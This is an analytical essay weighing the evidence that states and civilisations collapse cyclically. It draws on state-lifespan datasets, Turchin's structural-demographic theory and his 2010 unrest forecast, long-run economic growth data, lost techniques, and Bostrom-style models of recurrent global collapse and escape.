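*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) describes a dataset that Luke Kemp, a co-author of the ageing study, built with Oscar Rousham. The full version covers more than 440 states from 3100 BCE to 2021, drawn from Taagepera's surveys, Seshat, an encyclopedia of empires and a database of modern wars, with 22 additions from specialist works. Kemp acknowledges that the dates have a more basic weakness, because they follow common expert opinion and experts seldom define what they mean by the end of a state. One entry may record the destruction of a government, economy and society, while another records a coup after which the same officials went back to work.

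Kemp marks the dynastic changes in the data so that researchers can remove them. In *Why Societies Grow More Fragile and Vulnerable to Collapse as Time Passes*, Kemp and colleagues (2024) report that the ageing trend remained after they did so. This indicates that dynastic changes don't explain the whole pattern, but the remaining data still group conquests, constitutional changes and true collapses together. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge describes a stricter version of the data in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Even that version would count a state as ended if a neighbour absorbed it and it became a prosperous province.

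Some of the most famous collapses are also missing. Kemp excluded 30 societies, including the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), because their dates were too uncertain or because they might not qualify as states. The exclusions are reasonable for a study of states, but they mean that the best evidence for ageing concerns political regimes and is of little use for estimating how often whole societies lose their skills and population.

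Evidence on territory is equally hard to interpret. Ciliberti measured each empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered, and found that empires lasting less than three centuries typically grew by about half and then kept their territory until the end. Longer-lived empires shrank before they fell. A state can run out of money or split into factions without losing territory, so Ciliberti goes too far in inferring that rare outside shocks, such as invasions or climate crises, probably destroyed most large empires.

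State lifespans would be a poor test of internal cycles even if every date were correct. In *Retrodicting the Rise, Spread, and Fall of Large-Scale States* (2022), James Bennett simulated the agrarian states of the Old World and made each one prone to collapse when it had too many elites. Only about 30 percent of the simulated states fell this way, and growing neighbours annexed the rest first. If real history worked like that, most recorded lifespans would depend more on a state's neighbours than on its internal condition, and the risk of a state ending could stay flat as it aged even if there were a real cycle. The simulation can't show that such a cycle existed, because Bennett built it into the model.

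Closer study of single regions may be more informative. The Pueblo farmers of what is now the south-western United States went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 CE, at intervals of 190, 255 and 140 years. In each crisis, population and maize production fell and violence rose. Archaeologists found that recovery from shocks slowed before the collapses, a common sign that a system is losing resilience. This is more direct evidence of internal weakening than a table of dates, but three intervals in one dry region cannot establish a general law.

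### Do crises follow a standard course?

In secular cycle theory, a crisis relieves the pressures that caused it, which allows the next expansion. If crises usually worked this way, certain consequences should tend to occur together.

*All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether societal crises follow a common pattern, using CrisisDB, a database of 168 historical crises from prehistory to the industrial age. (Ciliberti's list of empires also has 168 entries, by coincidence.) For each crisis, the researchers recorded consequences such as war, epidemics and constitutional reform. These consequences were uncorrelated with one another, and the overall set was largely unpredictable. The paper concludes that there is no typical societal crisis. Turchin is a co-author, so this criticism does not come from a rival school.

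A related analysis of the same number of crises scores severity by counting how many of 15 possible outcomes occurred. If each outcome had an independent 30 percent chance of occurring, the combinations would vary so much that two crises chosen at random would match on all 15 only about once in 3,500 comparisons.

*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) compares the pattern to a ginkgo leaf, whose narrow stem opens into a wide blade, because similar pressures lead societies into crisis but the outcomes vary widely. In sixteenth-century France, religious wars, famine and disease killed more than three million people, and the ruling dynasty fell. Russia under Tsar Alexander II and the United States in the Progressive Era faced comparable pressures but escaped the worst through reform, sometimes combined with repression. *Crises Averted* acknowledges that structural-demographic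 theory doesn't explain which outcome will follow.

The account of how pressure builds may be right, but a cycle also requires crises to have a consistent consequence, such as a large fall in population, that returns societies to their starting point. CrisisDB shows no sign of one. Societies might still go through repeated crises, each starting from different conditions and taking a different amount of time to develop. CrisisDB also can't reliably show how often the same pressures didn't lead to a crisis, because the researchers selected cases that showed signs of trouble.

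Hartley (2024), in *State Crisis Theory*, argues that crises during worsening scarcity have different causes and courses from those in societies that have enough. The farming states behind most of the evidence often faced worsening scarcity, while rich industrial countries would usually have enough. Hartley presents these as hypotheses that still need testing on a large set of cases.

### Turchin's forecast for 2010–2020

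In February 2010 Turchin published a letter in *Nature* predicting that the next decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. He based this on a rise in the Political Stress Indicator for the United States. Yet riots in the main Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years, and the psychologist Steven Pinker was about to publish a well-known book arguing that violence had fallen.

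Ten years later, Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against an international archive of political events. They counted riots, defined as violent clashes involving more than 100 people, and peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people. In the United States and Britain, the yearly numbers rose about tenfold after 2010. There were also large increases in France, Italy and Spain. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the forecast had been accurate.

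Turchin published his prediction that unrest would rise in advance, which historical theories rarely allow, and he was right about the direction. It is less clear how much this supports the theory, because the letter gave no size for the increase and even a modest rise would have counted. Unrest was also near a low point in 2010, and things near a low point tend to go up. Suppose a rise was 90 percent likely if the theory was right and 50 percent likely if it was wrong. Someone who had given the theory a 30 percent chance of being right should then have raised that to about 44 percent, so the evidence is useful but far from decisive.

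The European evidence supports the forecast less than it seems to. The 2010 letter had a fitted model only for the United States. The British model appeared in 2017, after much of the decade had passed, and the other three countries had none. Unrest rose in all five countries at about the same time, although their earlier peaks had come at very different dates. A shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of social media, would explain this more easily than separate pressures in five countries that happened to build up together. Turchin and Korotayev themselves accept that countries in a closely connected world are not independent cases.

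The measurements are also limited by the archive's heavy reliance on press reports. To check them, the two researchers compared the archive's American riot counts with an independent database. The broad trends were similar, but the comparison stopped in 2010, just before the rise they wanted to confirm. American protest had also become more peaceful. Riots dominated the peak of the late 1960s, but after 2010 demonstrations were five times as common as riots. The theory was built to explain civil wars and bankrupt governments, which are very different from a surge in peaceful marches.

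Another possible explanation is a shorter cycle of about 50 years that Turchin had already identified in American violence. It peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and was due to peak again around 2020. The forecasting model leaves this cycle out, so a correct forecast cannot show which of the two processes was responsible. The shorter cycle is also unreliable, since the expected American peak of 1820 never came and Chinese data contain no such pattern.

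Turchin and Korotayev finished their analysis in January 2020, using data through 2018. In a postscript, they cited the pandemic and the protests after the police killing of George Floyd as signs that the trend was continuing. They had predicted neither event, and their theory isn't meant to predict triggers. They also noted that periods of unrest have typically lasted 10 to 15 years.

### How much testing has the theory had?

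The theory would depend less on one successful forecast if it had a long record of passing difficult tests against historical evidence. Turchin and Korotayev say it does, and list about twenty detailed studies of cases from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. They admit that Goldstone's first test was partly circular, because he had developed the theory from the same English evidence, but argue that most later studies used new data.

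A different problem is that the list includes only crises. Finding hardship, ambitious elites and debt before twenty breakdowns shows that these conditions often precede a breakdown. A proper test would also need many quiet periods, to see how often the same conditions occurred without a breakdown following. If they were just as common in quiet periods, they would not help predict breakdowns.

In November 2026 Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos published the first systematic map of the field. They screened 967 records and kept 127 works. Structural-demographic theory was the largest topic, at 28 percent, but the reviewers found many more works that assumed the theory and used it to interpret a particular country than works that tested it in a way it could fail. Only a quarter of the works were quantitative studies, while a third were theoretical pieces, book reviews and other secondary works. Turchin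 was an author of 35 percent of the works, and 30 percent engaged with Seshat, the historical database he helped create. The reviewers did not judge the quality of individual studies, so their map shows how narrow the base of evidence is but not whether the theory is true.

Relying on one database is risky because a single coding decision can affect many results. In 2019 several of Seshat's creators reported in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods, who punish people for wronging one another, appeared only after societies had become large and complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that most of the relevant entries were blank and that the original team had counted the blanks as evidence that no such belief existed. When Beheim's group used only the observed data, or filled the gaps by standard statistical methods, the result reversed. The journal retracted the paper in 2021.

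The mistake is easy to make. Suppose a people believed in such gods for a thousand years but learned to write only in the last two hundred. No document from the first eight centuries mentions the belief, so a researcher who enters "absent" for that period will conclude that the belief arrived along with scribes and officials. The retraction doesn't discredit work on cycles, which uses other variables, but it shows that a large dataset and a prestigious journal don't prevent such errors when records survive unevenly, and records of wages, taxes and short-lived kingdoms survive very unevenly.

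### Historians and the quantitative approach

Many historians doubt the search for regularities in history, for several reasons that Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos collect. Olivier Hekster argues that coincidence limits this search, and that the patterns depend on how closely one looks. A storm or an early death can decide a war, and no variable for elite competition will capture it. Lempert questions whether anyone can measure the key quantities consistently across societies. The Egyptologist John Baines warns that comparisons that leave out local context can hide as much as they reveal. Scholars also dispute the basic units of comparison. Ciliberti cites the historian Susan Reynolds, who objected that the Roman, British and Mongol empires have little in common beyond the label "empire".

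Turchin replies that unpredictable individuals can still produce predictable populations. Nobody can follow a single molecule in a gas, yet the laws of thermodynamics describe the gas very well. He adds that nobody rejects the physics of fluids because weather forecasts fail after a week or two. He also argues that societies can each be unique and still share features worth comparing.

The last point is surely right, since historians compare things whenever they call two events revolutions. The comparison with gases is weaker. A thimble of air contains more than 10^19 molecules, so their individual accidents cancel out almost perfectly. The largest list of states has fewer than 500 entries. With 324 states and a spread of 300 years, one can estimate the average lifespan to within about 17 years, if the states are independent. That is good enough to compare types of state but nearly useless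 for predicting how long a single state will last. States also fight, trade with and imitate one another, so their accidents don't cancel as neatly as those of molecules. Weather is the better comparison, because meteorology has sound general principles but can make useful forecasts only a short time ahead.

This argument might have made more progress if the two sides engaged with each other's work, but Walter Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world who is sympathetic to Turchin's methods, found that they mostly don't. In *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026), he looked at the 20 most recent works citing Turchin's founding book on the subject. One was a paper on Byzantine history, and none of the others were by historians. The same check for *Secular Cycles* found no conventional history. Scheidel had once commissioned a survey of such research for a journal of ancient history, to connect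 the two sides. It had gathered 16 citations, nine of them from its own authors, Turchin's circle or Turchin's journal.

Scheidel blames both historians and quantitative researchers. Historians tend to dismiss large comparisons as something their profession no longer does, and they train their students accordingly. Quantitative researchers publish in science journals or write popular books, and make little effort to reach historians, who know the sources best. As a result, in Scheidel's view, historians lack any larger framework for their detailed studies.

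Research on cycles may be harmed more, because specialists are most likely to notice a blank entry coded as a zero or a kingdom with the wrong dates. Whether states appear to age depends partly on such decisions, including whether to treat Augustus as founding a new Roman state in 27 BCE or taking over the existing one.

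## Did past collapses undo long-run growth?

We can't tell from the lifespans of states whether humanity as a whole moves in cycles, because a state can fall while most of what its people have achieved survives. We need to compare how much each fall destroys with how much the preceding rise added.

Suppose output grows by 0.2 percent a year for 300 years, which multiplies it by 1.82, and then a collapse occurs. If every collapse destroys 45 percent of output, each cycle ends where it began. If every collapse destroys 30 percent, each cycle ends 27 percent higher, and ten cycles multiply output elevenfold. Both cases have a collapse every 300 years, but only the first is a level series, which moves up and down within a fixed band. A technology that required ten times the starting output would never arrive in the first case, but would arrive after about 2,600 years in the second. A cyclical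 forecast for humanity therefore needs evidence of a level series, not just of repeated collapses.

The answer also depends on how growth is measured. If better farming lets the same land feed twice as many people equally well, output per person stays level even though technology has improved. Most of the economic evidence from before industrialisation concerns output per person, so a lack of growth in that measure doesn't prove that technology stopped improving.

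### Growing years and shrinking years

A few European countries have annual estimates of output per person that go back to the thirteenth or fourteenth century. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, used these and later data to separate the years in which output per person rose from those in which it fell. Average growth, *g*, is then

*g* = *f*₊*g*₊ + *f*₋*g*₋,

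where *f*₊ and *f*₋ are the shares of growing and shrinking years, and *g*₊ and *g*₋ are the average rates of change in those years. Because *g*₋ is negative, the second term measures how much the bad years cost. The table gives both terms for Britain and for a group of 18 countries that are now rich, in percent a year. Rounding explains the small mismatches.

| Place and period | Added by growing years | Lost in shrinking years | Average growth |
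|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1700–1750 | 1.48 | −1.33 | 0.15 |
| Britain, 1750–1800 | 1.34 | −0.91 | 0.43 |
| 18 countries, 1820–1870 | 2.47 | −1.08 | 1.40 |
| 18 countries, 1950–2008 | 2.72 | −0.16 | 2.55 |

Average growth in the 18 countries was 1.15 percentage points higher after 1950 than in 1820–1870. Broadberry and Wallis attribute 79 percent of that increase to economies shrinking less often and less severely, and 21 percent to changes in the years when they grew. Output per person used to fall in about a third of years, but after 1950 it fell in an eighth. Before the nineteenth century, the economies of Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain shrank about as often as they grew.

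The four countries also had different long-run paths. In Italy and Spain, booms and reversals cancelled out, so output per person, at least, had no trend before the nineteenth century. Britain and the Netherlands also had reversals, but they kept the gains they had made after the Black Death of the mid-fourteenth century and eventually overtook Italy and Spain.

Broadberry and Wallis doubt that technology explains the decline in economic shrinking. They reason that if new methods had raised growth by the same amount every year, growth in good years would have sped up, but it slowed. They also cite estimates that rising productivity accounts for only a sixth of the acceleration in British output between the 1760s and the mid-nineteenth century. The explanation they favour is institutions that keep politics stable. Since 1875, 2 percent of governments in the 18 countries have taken power irregularly,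 for example through a coup, compared with 23 percent elsewhere.

Broadberry and Wallis's argument against technology as the explanation is weaker than their description of the data. Suppose an economy alternates between growing by 3 percent and shrinking by 3 percent, and later grows by a steady 2 percent. At first, growing years add 1.5 points to the average growth rate and shrinking years subtract 1.5. Later, growing years add 2 points and there are no shrinking years. Their method would attribute three-quarters of the improvement to less shrinking, although no economy could sustain 2 percent growth for two centuries without new technology. Political stability might also be partly a result of wealth, and Broadberry and Wallis acknowledge that it is unclear how institutions produce stability.

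Their figures still help show how instability could slow modern growth. Suppose growing years were as good as in 1950–2008, but shrinking years were as common and severe as in 1820–1870. Average growth would be about 1 percent a year. If the shrinking years instead matched those of early eighteenth-century Britain, it would be about 0.3 percent. Frequent losses could therefore bring a modern economy close to stagnation even if its inventors were as productive as before, but those losses would have to be much worse than anything rich countries have experienced since 1950.

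### Bursts of growth that faded

Jack Goldstone, whose work on state breakdown underlies the structural-demographic theory, challenged the idea that economies barely grew before industrialisation. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, used the word "efflorescence" for a period in which population, living standards, cities and technology all advance together. Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, explained why such periods end. A cluster of innovations raises productivity, but the large gains stop once everyone has adopted them, and population growth absorbs any further increase in output. Societies usually keep the new techniques and remain at the higher level for generations, which Goldstone calls a ratchet effect.

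Holland in its Golden Age is the best-measured case. Its people improved their ships, fisheries, farms, drainage and windmills, and took over trade from Antwerp when war ruined that city. Between the 1540s and the 1590s, output per person rose by about 56 percent while the population grew from 337,000 to 462,000. Total output then kept rising until the 1640s, but output per person did not, because the population grew at least as fast. In 1800–1807, output per person was only 4.4 percent higher than in the 1590s.

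Song China (960–1279) had an earlier burst of growth. Edwards (2013) argues in *Economic Revolution* that the Song began an economic revolution nearly a millennium before England's, though of a premodern kind in which output per person grew slowly. Ironmakers in northern China widely used coke, a fuel made from coal, about 700 years before Abraham Darby used it in England. The Song lost the north to Jurchen invaders in 1127 and the rest of the country to the Mongols in 1279. Unlike Holland, China was conquered, so it is hard to tell how much its growth would have faded anyway.

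Efflorescences are better evidence for stagnation than for cycles. Holland's output per person rose and then stayed roughly level. England's record looks similar. According to Goldstone, its output per person rose by 135 percent between 1270 and 1750, almost entirely in two half-centuries, 1350–1400 and 1650–1700. Without those spurts, the increase would have been about 12 percent.

The best evidence that income per person stayed level is Goldstone's comparison of peaks. Before 1800, no leading economy in north-western Europe had an income per person much above what the richest parts of Italy and China had reached centuries earlier. This suggests that income per person had something like a ceiling. But the world's population grew from roughly 400 million in 1200 to about a billion in 1800, so total output must have grown considerably unless living standards fell by more than half, which nobody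 believes. The ceiling on income per person therefore did not apply to total output or know-how.

### Why did Britain's burst last?

Historians disagree about when Britain left the old pattern. In the estimates behind Broadberry's work, British output per person grew by 0.39 percent a year between the 1750s and the 1800s. Goldstone thinks this is too high because it assumes a remarkable boom in farming. The estimates imply that England and Wales produced 84 pounds of meat per person a year at the start of the nineteenth century, slightly more than the Chinese ate in beef and pork in 2018. Several other researchers estimate that farm output per person fell by about a quarter, and evidence on calories and body height also suggests a decline. With that correction, growth was 0.20 percent a year, about the same as the average since 1270. This weakens the table's comparison between the two halves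 of the eighteenth century, but it doesn't affect the comparison between 1820–1870 and 1950–2008.

By either account, growth continued after 1800, whereas earlier bursts had faded. The oldest explanation, which *Great Divergence and Great Convergence* by Goldstone traces to Karl Marx and Max Weber, is that Europe had been uniquely creative since the Middle Ages, while Asia peaked early and then froze or declined. Song China's ironworks and the lack of steady growth in Europe before 1800 both fit this view badly.

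Other historians emphasise Britain's circumstances. Kenneth Pomeranz pointed to accessible coal and the farmland of the Americas, which relieved the shortage of land and fuel that had limited other economies. Robert Allen argued that British wages were so high, and coal so cheap, that labour-saving machines were worth inventing there first. Both explanations account well for the start of the burst, but less well for why growth continued in countries with different wages and little coal.

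Falling birth rates can't explain how Britain escaped, because English birth rates rose after 1750 and began their lasting decline only in the 1870s. Population growth had absorbed earlier gains, so the decline may help explain why later gains per person lasted. Broadberry and Wallis would add political stability, which helps a country keep its gains but doesn't create them.

Edwards's distinction between premodern growth and modern, science-based growth most directly addresses why growth faded. Holland had one cluster of innovations and stopped growing once it had used them up. Industrial countries moved from steam and textiles to railways, chemicals and electricity, so new clusters arrived before the old ones were exhausted. Organised science plausibly explains this succession, but it became important to industry mainly after 1850, too late to explain the first steam engines. If that explanation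 is right, growth will last only as long as research keeps producing new clusters.

### Ten thousand years of larger societies

Estimates of output per person cover only a few centuries and a few countries. *The Great Holocene Transformation* (Turchin, 2025) covers the past 10,000 years, during which small bands of foragers gave way to states that now contain 99.9 percent of humanity. Population, farm productivity, technology and political organisation all grew enormously. Turchin thinks farming made this growth possible and war between societies was its most important driver, because competition favoured large groups whose members could cooperate.

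His evidence comes from the Seshat database. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, recorded which polity, or independent political unit, occupied each of 30 places around the world at 100-year intervals, for a total of 414 polities. They combined 51 variables into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of administration, infrastructure, writing and money. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted average of these characteristics that captures as much of the variation between polities as possible. This average captured 77 percent of the variation. Scheidel reports that the figure in Turchin's book is 79 percent, for 536 polities.

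The best single measure would capture only about 11 percent (one ninth) of the variation if the nine characteristics were unrelated, and all of it if they were perfectly correlated. Capturing 79 percent corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.76 between any two characteristics, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A society with a large population, for example, usually also has officials, roads and written records.

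Turchin and colleagues found evidence of a long-run trend by plotting the measure against time. It generally rose, with some reversals, in regions that had little or no contact with one another. The 79 percent figure alone doesn't show a trend, because endless cycles could produce it if populations, bureaucracies and roads grew and shrank together. The size of the largest society is simpler evidence. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, estimates that it grew from hundreds of people to billions over the past 12,000 years, and an increase of seven orders of magnitude can't be a fluctuation around a constant level.

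Turchin's critics mostly dispute the path societies took and what caused it. In 2026, *Cliodynamics*, a journal of quantitative history, published a forum on the book. One contribution, *Battling Conceptual Inertia*, calls the project a landmark but argues that Seshat's indirect measures of government and inequality may hide large differences between places and periods. It describes societies' paths as uneven and dependent on local events. *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory* compares Turchin's results with other databases, including one on chiefdoms at the University of Pittsburgh, and concludes that states emerged in several ways and from several causes. Scheidel adds that the theory does not easily explain the huge Inca empire, which arose without the horses that Turchin treats as important elsewhere.

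A single scale may not be the best summary. In an earlier analysis, *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) found that 271 societies in an improved version of the Seshat data fell into two broad types containing five smaller groups. Societies may therefore have risen in a few large jumps rather than gradually.

These criticisms weaken the claim that war drove the whole process, because two things can grow together without one causing the other. They are much less of a problem for the claim that societies became larger and more complex. But the measure concerns organisation, and much of it reflects size. An empire could grow by conquest without its people learning anything new, so the evidence about knowledge has to come from cases in which people lost it.

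### What did people actually forget?

Collapses have sometimes destroyed important skills, but usually only in one region.

| What people lost | Where and for how long | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Greece, about 1200 to 800 BCE | Writing continued in Egypt, Assyria and Phoenicia, and a related script continued in Cyprus |
| The ability to read Linear B, the old Greek script | Everywhere, from about 1200 BCE to 1952 CE | Clay tablets, which Michael Ventris deciphered |
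| Large-scale building in concrete | Western Europe, from about the sixth century to the nineteenth | Written descriptions, lime mortar and brick domes in the eastern empire |
| Brickmaking | Britain, from the fifth century to about the twelfth | Brickmaking continued in Italy and the eastern empire |

Linear B was easy to lose because few people knew it. Scribes in the Mycenaean palaces used its nearly 90 syllable signs to keep accounts of goods, land and workers, and there is no sign that other Greeks wrote letters or stories in it. When the palaces fell, nobody needed the accounts or trained new scribes. After this regional collapse, Greece went without writing for some four centuries, then gained a better system by adapting the alphabet of the neighbouring Phoenicians, which had only about two dozen letters and was much easier to learn.

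Roman concrete shows that a written description may not be enough to preserve a technique. Roman builders mixed lime with volcanic ash to make a mortar that set even under water, and they used concrete to roof very large spaces. The dome of the Pantheon in Rome, finished in about 126 CE, is 43 metres across, and nobody in Europe built a wider one until the cathedral dome in Florence in 1436. Monks copied the architect Vitruvius's account of the ash mortar throughout the Middle Ages, but the state that had paid for giant baths and harbours was gone, along with the supply of ash and the crews who had learned the work by doing it. Much of the loss was therefore a loss of customers and organisation, but it still lasted more than a thousand years.

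These cases fit the Seshat research, in which Turchin and colleagues suggest that their nine characteristics sometimes predict one another poorly because a society can keep some while losing others. A collapse can break up an empire, for instance, without destroying its script or coins. The losses were too partial and local to return humanity to an earlier level.

### Would one connected world protect knowledge?

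When several societies knew a technique, it could survive the collapse of one of them. This protection depended on how many societies knew the technique and whether they could fail separately. Suppose five societies know a technique, and each has a 20 percent chance of losing it in any given century. If these risks are independent, the chance that all five lose it in the same century is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If there is also a 2 percent chance per century of a disaster that makes all five lose it together, the total risk is just over 2 percent, more than 60 times as high, and adding more societies would hardly reduce it.

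Separation also had a drawback. Darby had to rediscover coke smelting because the Chinese method had not reached England. But isolated peoples could sometimes invent the same thing on their own. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (2020) reports that farming villages developed independently in about a dozen regions. A technique that many peoples can discover unaided is hard to lose permanently, even if recovering it takes a very long time.

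A connected world makes small losses less likely. Useful methods spread within years, and thousands of libraries and computers hold the same textbooks, so the fall of one country would erase very little written knowledge. But connection makes it easier for a war, an epidemic or a financial crisis to affect every country at once. Connection also encourages specialisation. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) points out that technology and even food supplies now depend on so many roles that no small group could reproduce them.

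The danger is therefore greatest for skills that few people practise and that depend on many suppliers. Brickmaking or basic medicine would probably survive in some region after almost any disaster. Making advanced computer chips is more vulnerable, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the machines that print their finest patterns. If a war destroyed ASML's factories and scattered its staff, engineers elsewhere would still have patents, textbooks and working machines to take apart, which is far more than medieval builders had from Vitruvius. But they would have to relearn much of the craft and rebuild the network of suppliers, which would take much longer if the disaster also struck those suppliers.

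## Could global collapse keep recurring, and would it prevent advanced AI?

Industrial civilisation has never collapsed worldwide, so there is no record from which to estimate how often such collapses would occur or how often survivors would rebuild. A prediction of a long series of global collapses therefore has to rest on an argument about what would cause them. Bostrom described the properties such a cause would need, and few candidates have them.

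### What endless collapse would require

After a global collapse, humanity might die out, survive without ever rebuilding, or rebuild. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a collapse that people survive but that makes rebuilding permanently impossible, so he concentrates on the case in which they rebuild. The new civilisation might then last, or it might fall again. For the falling and rebuilding to continue without end, the cause must meet three conditions:

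1. It must bring down every advanced civilisation, because a cause that depends on particular circumstances would eventually miss one.
2. It must never be strong enough to kill everyone, because extinction would end the series.
3. No civilisation can have a realistic chance of overcoming it, because a single success would also end the series.

Bostrom says that for global collapse to keep recurring would require a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism". It would work like a thermostat, pushing civilisation down whenever it rose too far and always letting it rise again.

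Nuclear war could destroy a civilisation and leave survivors, but governments can avoid it, as they have since 1945. An engineered plague might kill everyone. Tainter's theory that societies need ever more resources to sustain their growing complexity comes closer to meeting the conditions, because every society has problems to solve, but Tainter allowed that a new source of energy could meet that need. Rivalry among elites fails the third condition, which allows no escapes. *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) describes four societies that avoided the worst of such a crisis through reform, although such escapes were rare among the crises studied.

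A defender of recurrence could reply that each collapse might have a different cause, with a war ending one civilisation and a plague the next. That is more plausible, but the defender can then no longer claim that escape is impossible. Each cycle carries some chance of escape, and the size of that chance determines how long the cycling lasts.

### How long could the cycling last?

Suppose every cycle has a 10 percent chance of being the last, either because civilisation breaks through to a much higher level of technology or because humanity dies out. The chance that the cycling continues after *n* cycles is then 0.9 to the power of *n*, which is 48 percent after 7 cycles, 10 percent after 22 and 1 percent after 44. If a cycle takes 1,000 years, there is a 90 percent chance that the cycling ends within 22,000 years, about a tenth of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If the chance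 of ending is only 1 percent per cycle, the cycling still ends eventually, but it takes 229 cycles to reach a 90 percent chance that it has.

Bostrom identifies one way out of this conclusion, which is for the chance of a breakout to shrink towards zero fast enough. If *p*ₖ is the chance in cycle *k*, the chance of cycling for ever is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

As long as no single cycle is certain to be the last, this product stays above zero only if the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite. If the chance of breaking out halves each cycle, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the sum is only 20 percent, and about 81 percent of histories never break out. If the chance shrinks more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of the initial 10 percent, the sum grows without limit and every history eventually breaks out.

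But the cycling can last a very long time. In the slower case, a tenth of histories are still cycling after about five billion cycles, while the Earth will probably become uninhabitable in about 600 million years. Bostrom's result that the pattern will almost surely break is therefore correct but less useful than it sounds. If escape gets steadily harder, even slowly, the cycling could continue for as long as the Earth is habitable.

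### Does running out of resources make escape harder?

Resource depletion is the best candidate for such a cause, because each civilisation uses the easiest coal, oil and ore first. The essay *fruit picking as an existential risk* puts this into a formula. Once a civilisation can destroy itself, it faces a yearly risk *r* of doing so, and it needs *N* years to become safe by settling around other stars. Each collapse multiplies the time required by a factor *f*, which the essay calls friction. The chance that the *k*th civilisation succeeds is then

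(1 − *r*) raised to the power *N* × *f* ᵏ⁻¹.

With *N* = 120 years, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Friction | Second civilisation, 0.1% yearly risk | Third civilisation, 0.1% yearly risk | Second civilisation, 0.3% yearly risk | Third civilisation, 0.3% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 84% | 79% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 62% | 15% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 15% | almost 0 | 0.3% | almost 0 |

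The chance falls fast enough that its sum is finite, so this kind of depletion does meet Bostrom's condition for escapes upwards. If friction is 4 and the yearly risk is 0.3 percent, all the civilisations after ours would have a combined chance of only about 24 percent, even if people always managed to rebuild. If friction is 1.4 and the risk is 0.1 percent, the combined chance is over 99 percent. The answer depends almost entirely on friction, which, according to the essay, nobody can sensibly estimate even to within a factor of ten.

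Friction also may not keep multiplying. Coal and rich ores run out, but sunlight, wind and rivers don't, so the difficulty should level off once a civilisation relies on them. If friction stopped rising after making progress 16 times slower, the cycling would last longer but still end. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, each later civilisation would have a 15 percent chance of success, and 15 more attempts would give about a 91 percent chance that at least one succeeded.

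Depletion also doesn't prevent extinction. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who studied recovery from collapse, estimates the risk of natural extinction at about 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. This is about 0.1 percent per thousand-year cycle, and it doesn't fall from one cycle to the next. After two million years, only a tenth of possible histories would still be cycling, even if no civilization could advance far enough to leave the cycle.

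A civilisation short of energy and metal might also never regain its predecessor's level of technology. If it couldn't build nuclear weapons, for example, nuclear war couldn't destroy it. Severe resource depletion would therefore tend to turn repeated collapse into a permanent plateau below today's level. Bostrom likewise thinks a plateau could last longer than a cycle, because complete stasis might be stable, for example under a government with great powers of surveillance, whereas repeated collapse never settles into a stable state.

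### A simulation of collapse and recovery

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In each, civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. The civilisation collapses if the stock runs out or if a random disaster strikes. It then loses some of its technology, lies dormant for a time, and starts again with a set fraction of its original resources. The researchers ran each scenario 200 times with slightly different values. The table gives the main settings and average results for five of the ten scenarios.

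| Scenario | Starting stock | Used per year | Dormant years | Stock after recovery | Yearly chance of disaster | Collapses | Time active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 20 | 80% | 0.05% | None in about two-thirds of runs | 99% |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 0 | About 2 | 87% |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 60 | 20% | 0.1% | About 7.5 | 57% |
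| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 100 | 10% | 0 | About 6.6 | 38% |

Seven of the ten scenarios collapsed in every run. The centralised surveillance state collapsed most often, nearly ten times on average. These results are weak evidence that civilisations tend to collapse repeatedly, because they follow almost directly from the settings. In the Ouroboros scenario, a stock of 800, used at 1.3 a year, lasts about 615 years. After 70 dormant years, civilisation restarts with 280, which lasts another 215 years. It collapses again in about year 900, lies dormant for 70 years and is active for the last 30. This calculation gives two collapses and 86 percent of the time active, which almost matches the simulation. The Golden Age scenario never collapses because it uses up nothing and faces no disasters.

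Blanco and colleagues chose values for the depth of collapse and the speed of recovery to explore contrasting futures, and they say these values are "not based on empirical observation". In their simulation, resources also return to the same fraction of the original stock after every collapse, so the second recovery is no harder than the first. They therefore assume the repetition that a theory of recurrent collapse would have to explain.

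The model also provides no way to escape. Technology grows by a fixed amount each year, and even in the fastest-growing scenarios, a thousand uninterrupted years would only multiply it by seven, which growth of 2 percent a year would do in less than a century. In the model, more advanced technology doesn't reduce resource use, lower the risk of disaster or speed up recovery. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that they left out breakthroughs such as artificial general intelligence, and that fusion power or asteroid mining could enlarge the stock of resources.

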